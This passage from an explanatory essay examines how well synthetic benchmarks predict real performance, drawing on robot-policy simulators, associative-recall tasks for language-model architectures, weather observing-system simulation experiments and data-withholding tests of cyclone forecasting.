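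Two metrics were used to measure how well simulated scores agreed with real ones. The Pearson correlation is 1 if simulated scores rise in a straight line with real ones, and 0 if there is no linear relationship. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures ranking mistakes. When the simulator puts two policies in the wrong order, the size of the mistake is the gap between their real success rates. MMRV is the average of each policy's largest mistake. This made-up example has three policies and two simulators.

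| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C | Correlation | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real success | 80% | 50% | 45% | | |
| First simulator | 70% | 30% | 40% | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Second simulator | 40% | 60% | 30% | −0.06 | 0.20 |

Each simulator puts one pair in the wrong order. The first reverses B and C, which are almost equally good, while the second ranks B above A, which is much better.

Across three tasks with a robot developed at Google, SIMPLER had an average correlation of 0.924 with the real results and an MMRV of 0.056. A common alternative, which measures how closely each policy's actions match recorded demonstrations, had a correlation of only 0.308. However, the comparison included only six policies, and three were the same system at the beginning of training, 15% of the way through and at the end. A simulator could get much of the ranking right simply because a barely trained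 policy does badly at every task. By a standard approximation, a correlation of 0.92 measured on six policies is compatible with a true value from about 0.4 to 0.99.

Better evidence came from testing a prediction of the simulator on a real robot. In simulation, the policy Octo-Base never succeeded when the robot arm had its original texture, but succeeded 29.3% of the time with one of the adjusted textures. Another policy, RT-1-X, was less sensitive to the arm's appearance. Li and colleagues then wrapped the real arm in several kinds of gift paper and found the same difference between the two policies.

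More realism did not always help. In a test with three policies opening and closing drawers, the MMRV was 0.087 without the visual corrections. It rose to 0.142 when the researchers corrected the background and the drawer but not the arm, and fell to 0.050 when they corrected all three. They suspect that a scene with mismatched parts can disrupt a policy more than one that looks artificial throughout.

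### Later simulators and an independent check

SIMPLER can't test policies that use a camera on the robot's wrist, because its background is a flat photograph. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead reconstructs whole scenes in three dimensions from short videos. Each policy made 20 attempts in each of six real scenes and 50 in each simulated copy. The average correlation between real and simulated results was 0.9, and the lowest for any scene was 0.81.

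This result required first training the policies briefly on about 350 simulated demonstrations from other scenes and tasks. Without that step, the correlation was too low to rank the policies accurately. *SimFoundry* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.911 for its own simulator without that training, over 0.59 higher than it reports for PolaRiS under the same conditions. The way experimenters use a simulator can therefore affect the correlation as much as their choice of simulator.

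Jain and colleagues also tested the policies on LIBERO, a widely used simulated benchmark that does not copy particular real scenes. Nearly all of them succeeded 90–95% of the time, so LIBERO could not show which was best. Their performance in the real scenes ranged from poor to good.

Most of these figures come from the people who built the simulators. *AutoEval* (2025) found that an automated system for running real trials agreed with human-run trials more closely than SIMPLER did. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) made a broader comparison, testing five newer policies on nine tabletop tasks and changing one aspect of the scene at a time. It used 11,800 simulated attempts and 1,115 real ones. The table gives the correlation between simulated and real success for SIMPLER and two other simulators, VLA-Arena and REALM.

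| What changed | SIMPLER | VLA-Arena | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance of the scene | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Arrangement of objects | 0.42 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Wording of the instruction | 0.09 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Objects to handle | Not tested | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.79 |

SIMPLER's average was less than half the figure its developers had reported. The policies, robot and tasks were different, so this isn't a strict replication, but someone choosing between new policies would face the same differences. The real scores were also noisy, because each policy had about 45 real attempts for each kind of change, which gives a 50% success rate a standard error of about seven percentage points. With only five policies, a few lucky attempts could reorder them and change the correlations considerably.

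In the same comparison, unfamiliar objects reduced the real robot's success most, followed by new arrangements. REALM reproduced this order, but in VLA-Arena new arrangements had by far the largest effect. The paper concludes that a good simulator should make policies fail for the same reasons as in reality. This is sensible advice, but the evidence that such simulators also rank policies better comes from only three simulators.

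Success rates carried over less well than rankings. *GSWorld* (2025) tested two policies on four tasks, and they averaged 50% and 55% success on the real robot but 41% and 43.5% in simulation. On every task where the real results differed, the better policy also scored higher in simulation, but the simulator understated success by 6 to 20 points. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found slightly higher scores in its simulator than in reality. Without some real trials, an experimenter would not know whether to adjust a simulated success rate up or down.

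The simulator in that last study is a neural network trained on recordings of robots. The one in *RoboWorld* (2026) is too, and the paper reports a correlation of 0.989 with a leaderboard of real trials for eight policies. If this result holds up, a learned simulator can rank policies very well. However, it has no written rules from which to compute correct answers. Jain and colleagues found that another learned simulator, Ctrl-World, often showed objects behaving impossibly when the robot touched them, and ranked policies badly.

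### What a correlation compares

The newest benchmarks include physical trials from the start. *X2Real* (2026), from the company X Square Robot, covers 44 tasks that test ten abilities, including memory, tool use and coordination between two arms. Its developers tuned the simulated arms until they followed the real ones to within millimetres. The paper reports a correlation of 0.84 between simulated and real scores, which it describes as a result for one model trained only on real data. The correlation therefore presumably shows that tasks that were hard for that model in simulation were also hard for it in reality, but it doesn't establish that simulated scores would identify the better of two models.

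*H2RBench* (2026) calculates its correlations over 16 combinations of method and task, which gives more data points than comparing a few methods. However, differences between tasks can hide errors in how a simulator ranks the methods. Suppose two methods succeed 90% and 80% of the time on an easy task and 20% and 10% on a hard one. A simulator that gives 80% and 90% on the easy task and 10% and 20% on the hard one ranks the worse method higher on both tasks, yet the correlation over the four pairs of actual and simulated success rates is 0.96. *H2RBench* therefore also reports the MMRV within each task, which would expose this error.

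Some simulated scenes are too difficult to recreate in the real world. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) builds simulated scenes from existing robot videos but could check its ranking of policies against reality on only one task, putting a carrot on a plate. Two policies succeeded in both simulation and reality, and the third failed in both. This agreement is encouraging, but three policies on one task are little evidence about the rest of the benchmark.

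### Training in a synthetic world

Many researchers train robots and software agents in simulators, and some of the skills carry over to the real world. Whether the scores carry over is a separate question. An agent might learn to open real drawers by training in a simulator where its success rate is much higher than in reality. A simulator might also rank policies in exactly the order of their real-world performance and still be a poor place to train them.

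Training robots in a simulator can make it a worse test of how they will perform in the real world. For *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) scanned a real space and built a virtual replica. They trained robots to navigate in simulation, then tested them in both the replica and the real space. The correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18, largely because the robots had learned to slide along the simulator's walls in a way that real walls prevent. After the researchers changed the simulator's settings, the correlation rose to 0.844. SIMPLER avoids much of this problem by testing policies trained on real data, which have had no chance to learn the simulator's quirks.

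The *Practical Recipe* comparison shows most clearly that agreement with real results can improve even when performance in simulation does not. A small amount of training in REALM raised the average correlation between simulated and real results from 0.785 to 0.878, even though some policies became worse at certain simulated tasks. Ten demonstrations per task gave the best agreement. With 20 demonstrations, the policies seemed to learn fixed movements for the simulated tasks, and their pattern of failures became less like the pattern in the real tests.

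Studies of web agents provide evidence about whether the benefits of training in synthetic worlds carry over to real websites, but not about whether evaluation results do. Zhang and colleagues report that agents trained on their repaired synthetic websites improved on three established benchmarks. In *Fara-1.5*, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained agents on a mixture of live websites and six synthetic ones, including an email service and a calendar, where an agent can practise sending messages without consequences. Their 9-billion-parameter model completed 63.4% of tasks on a benchmark of popular real sites, nearly twice as many as an earlier version. But they also improved the system that produced the demonstrations and the checks on its output, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the synthetic sites.

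### A recall task for language models

In language modelling, researchers use synthetic tasks to compare network designs without the cost of training large models. The best-studied of these tasks is associative recall, which means finding something that appeared earlier in the text. A network reads pairs such as "K 4, T 9, R 2", and when K appears again it should answer 4. The pairs change with every sequence, so the network can't memorise them during training.

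By 2023, several designs based on gated convolutions (which combine nearby and distant symbols using fixed patterns of weights) could solve this task perfectly. These designs run faster than transformers on long texts, and their perfect scores suggested that they were just as good at recall. *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) tested this on real text by training 17 language models on the Pile, a large collection of documents, and found that transformers still predicted the text better.

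To find out why, they separated out the tokens (words or parts of words) that a model might predict by recall. A token counted if it completed a pair of tokens that had already appeared in the same text, unless the pair was so common in the training data that a model could have memorised it. These tokens made up only 6.4% of the text but accounted for 82% of the gap between the designs on average.

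Hyena, one of the gated-convolution models, had an average loss of 2.45 nats per symbol at about 160 million parameters, compared with 2.40 for a transformer. On the recall cases alone, the losses were 1.61 and 0.77. These cases made up 6.4% of symbols, so the difference of 0.84 added about 0.05 to Hyena's average loss, which accounts for the whole gap. For a simpler design without gating, recall explained only about 40% of the gap.

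The 82% figure was therefore measured on real text. The synthetic task in use at the time was misleading because it tested recall of only one item per sequence, always at the same place, from a vocabulary of fewer than 50 symbols. Arora and colleagues designed a harder version, multi-query associative recall (MQAR), with several queries per sequence at varying positions and a much larger vocabulary. On this version, the same designs did worse than transformers, as they did on real text.

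MQAR's designers already knew about the gap, so the task did not predict it, but it helped them explain and then reduce it. They proved that gated convolutions, unlike transformers, need a wider network as the sequence gets longer. Hybrids that added a small amount of input-dependent attention closed 97.4% of the gap on real text. This is stronger evidence that results carry over than a matching ranking of models, because changing the cause they had identified in the synthetic task had the expected effect on language.

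### Later checks on synthetic language tasks

In *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025) questioned how to interpret a model's failure at MQAR. They ran more than 3,000 training experiments and found that transformers learned the task at a wide range of learning rates, which set the size of each adjustment during training. Hyena and another efficient design, Mamba, learned it only within a narrow range that the original experiments could easily have missed. With a suitable rate, Mamba solved versions of the task that it had seemed unable to learn.

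A low score could thus mean that a network can't represent the solution, or only that the experimenters trained it badly. Both problems matter in practice, but they call for different remedies. Scores can also depend heavily on the random seed. In *Adaptive Memory Decay for Log-Linear Attention* (2026), five training runs of the same baseline network, which differed only in their seed, averaged 35.1% on sequences with four pairs, while the best run scored 99.4%. An experimenter who trained the network only once could have concluded either that it solves the task or that it fails.

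Results for transformers can mislead in the same way. *Voltic* (2026) tested networks on versions of MQAR in which the pairs change or some observations are wrong. The transformer did poorly under the shared training settings, but training it on an easier task first recovered much of the lost accuracy. Seven models scored above 99.8% on the standard task, so that task no longer separates good designs from very good ones.

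Other synthetic tasks have a mixed record of predicting performance on natural language. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) found that the Mamba2 network did very well on synthetic knowledge tasks and worse on synthetic reasoning tasks, and reports that this pattern matches results on natural text. *Quantifying Memory Utilization with Effective State-Size* (2025) notes that scores on MAD, a set of small synthetic tasks, have correlated with the performance of large language models, but adds that modeling language has additional requirements. The paper that introduced MAD, *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* (2024), describes recall as a test of only direct lookup.

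*HELMET* (2024) compared several synthetic tasks for finding information in long documents with more realistic ones. Scores on the synthetic tasks correlated less strongly with realistic performance than scores on tests built from retrieved documents did. The correlation was stronger for synthetic tasks that were more complex or that surrounded the target with distracting items instead of irrelevant essays. Making a synthetic task hard in the same ways as real use seems to help, but the designer has to find out what those ways are.

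### How weather scientists calibrate simulated tests

Weather scientists have dealt with the same problem for decades. Before a government pays for a new satellite, it wants to know how much the satellite would improve forecasts, but nobody can collect real observations from an instrument that doesn't exist. Researchers therefore use observing-system simulation experiments, which Hoffman and Atlas reviewed in *Future Observing System Simulation Experiments* (2016). A typical experiment has five steps:

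1. Run a detailed weather model for weeks or months without correcting it, and treat the result, called the nature run, as the true atmosphere.
2. Check that its storms, winds and temperatures have realistic statistics.
3. Calculate what the existing instruments and the proposed one would have measured in this atmosphere, and add realistic errors.
4. Give these observations to a different forecast model, once with the new instrument and once without it.
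5. Compare both forecasts with the nature run, which is known everywhere and at every moment.

Like a generating program, the nature run supplies a complete answer key, including for places that no real instrument observes. The main danger is that the forecast model may be too similar to the model that produced the nature run. If the two models are the same, researchers call the setup an identical-twin experiment, and its results usually look too good.

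Suppose, for example, that errors in the starting conditions contribute 2 degrees to a forecast's typical error, and the new satellite would reduce this to 1 degree. In an identical-twin experiment, the forecast model has no errors of its own, so the satellite halves the total error. In reality, the model's faults might independently contribute another 2 degrees. The satellite would then reduce the total by only 21%, from √(2² + 2²), or 2.83 degrees, to √(1² + 2²), or 2.24 degrees. Using two different versions of the same model, sometimes called fraternal twins, reduces this problem, but the versions still share many faults.

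Researchers also calibrate the experiment against reality. They withhold an existing instrument's real observations from a real forecasting system and measure how much worse the forecasts get. They then withhold the instrument's simulated observations from the simulated system and measure the same thing. If forecasts get 2% worse in reality and 6% worse in simulation, the simulated set-up exaggerates the instrument's value, and they adjust it, for example by changing the errors they add to the observations. Agreement on existing instruments is a reason to believe the result for a new one, though it isn't proof.

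Both precautions apply to synthetic tests of world models. MoSim's performance in MuJoCo resembles an identical-twin experiment, because MoSim's built-in assumptions closely match the simulator's equations. A learner that resembled the generating program less would better indicate how the method might do on real objects. Arora and colleagues' recall task has been calibrated in a sense, because it reproduces a difference between model designs that they had already measured on real text. Most synthetic tests of world models have no comparable check.

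### Objections about size, concepts and prior knowledge

Real environments are far larger than any of these worlds, and they are also open. A city gains new streets, shops and types of vehicle that nobody had listed as possible states. Experimenters can study the effect of size by varying the size of the synthetic world, as Vafa and colleagues did with the length of the walker's line. A trend in the scores is more informative than one score, but it doesn't show what would happen if the network and its training data grew as well. Openness is harder to reproduce. Tests with unfamiliar rules imitate it, but their designers have to think of each surprise in advance.

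A deeper objection is that someone chose the concepts in a synthetic world, whereas nobody has written a list of variables for the real one. A model of the real world may divide things up in ways that don't match human words, which is the central difficulty in ARC's vault problem.

The mismatch between a model's variables and human concepts also occurs in synthetic worlds, where experimenters can study it. Othello-GPT, for example, encodes discs as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. Experimenters could also create such mismatches on purpose, for instance by writing two programs that produce the same observations but describe the world with different variables. A good method for reading a network should work with either description. This would test whether the method can translate between two adequate descriptions, but it would not address the case that worries ARC most, in which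 a human concept has no clear counterpart in the model.

Prior knowledge also makes it harder to generalize from these experiments. Many of them train a small network from scratch, while a large language model has been trained on text about maps, chess and gravity before the test. That knowledge could prevent the small network's mistakes or cause new ones. Many recent benchmarks test large models in synthetic worlds directly, but experimenters then lose control over the training data, which was one of the main attractions of the approach, and may end up measuring how strongly a model is biased toward familiar laws.

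It is better to study both small and large models. Experimenters can find a pattern in a small network under controlled conditions, then look for it in a large model. For example, Shai and colleagues found belief states in a small transformer, and Balcells and colleagues later found them in existing language models. The finding has at least carried over to other models, although both teams tested it with artificial sequences.

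A network may fail to learn the real structure of a synthetic world because that world is simple. If a shortcut gives nearly perfect predictions, further training does little to improve on it. Richer data may make the shortcut fail often enough for the network to learn the real structure. The difference between Othello networks trained on random games and those trained on championship games shows how much the data can matter. The dispute over planetary orbits shows that a failure can be specific to one training method.

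This is a good reason not to say that large models must have the same flaw. But richer data also contain more shortcuts, and anyone who thinks richer data remove a particular failure should be able to cite a test in which it disappears. The useful next step is to identify the cause in the simple world and then look for it in the rich one, as Arora and colleagues did with recall. If they had reported only the synthetic score, much less of their conclusion would have survived Okpekpe and Orvieto's criticism of the training settings.

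### Withholding real data

Control over what a model learns is one advantage of synthetic worlds that experimenters can also get with real data. They can remove some real events from the training data, test the model on those events, and check its answers against the record of what happened.

*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a neural network can forecast cyclones stronger than any in its training data. A gray swan is an event that is possible but so rare that the training data may not include one. The researchers trained several versions of FourCastNet, a neural network that forecasts the weather, on global data from 1979 to 2015. They trained one version on all the data and another on data without tropical cyclones of Category 3 or above (sustained winds of at least 178 km/h). They then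 tested the versions on Category 5 cyclones (at least 252 km/h) from 2018 to 2023.

All the versions forecast the weather in general about equally well, but the one trained without strong cyclones could not forecast Category 5 storms accurately and underestimated their strength. This failure did not show up in average accuracy, the usual test, because strong cyclones occupy a tiny part of the globe for a small part of the year.

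The training data for two further versions lacked strong cyclones in only one region, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. Both versions still showed some skill at forecasting Category 5 storms in that region. The network could apparently generalize from strong storms in one region to strong storms in another, but not from weaker storms to stronger ones.

Kang and colleagues' video generators had shown much the same pattern in simulated physics. They generalized to new combinations of familiar elements but not to conditions outside the training range. The two results concern different kinds of network and very different worlds, so their agreement may be partly a coincidence. Still, such agreement would make a synthetic finding more credible, and looking for it takes much less work than writing a complete program of the atmosphere.

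A test on withheld data covers only recorded events, so unlike a generating program, it can't show what a cyclone would have done over a slightly warmer ocean. Sun and colleagues used ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. ERA5 tends to understate the peak winds of the strongest cyclones, so a forecast that matched it exactly could still be too weak. The experimenter also has to remove every trace of the withheld events. This is straightforward for storms with known dates, but much harder for a language model, whose training data may describe the same event in thousands of documents.
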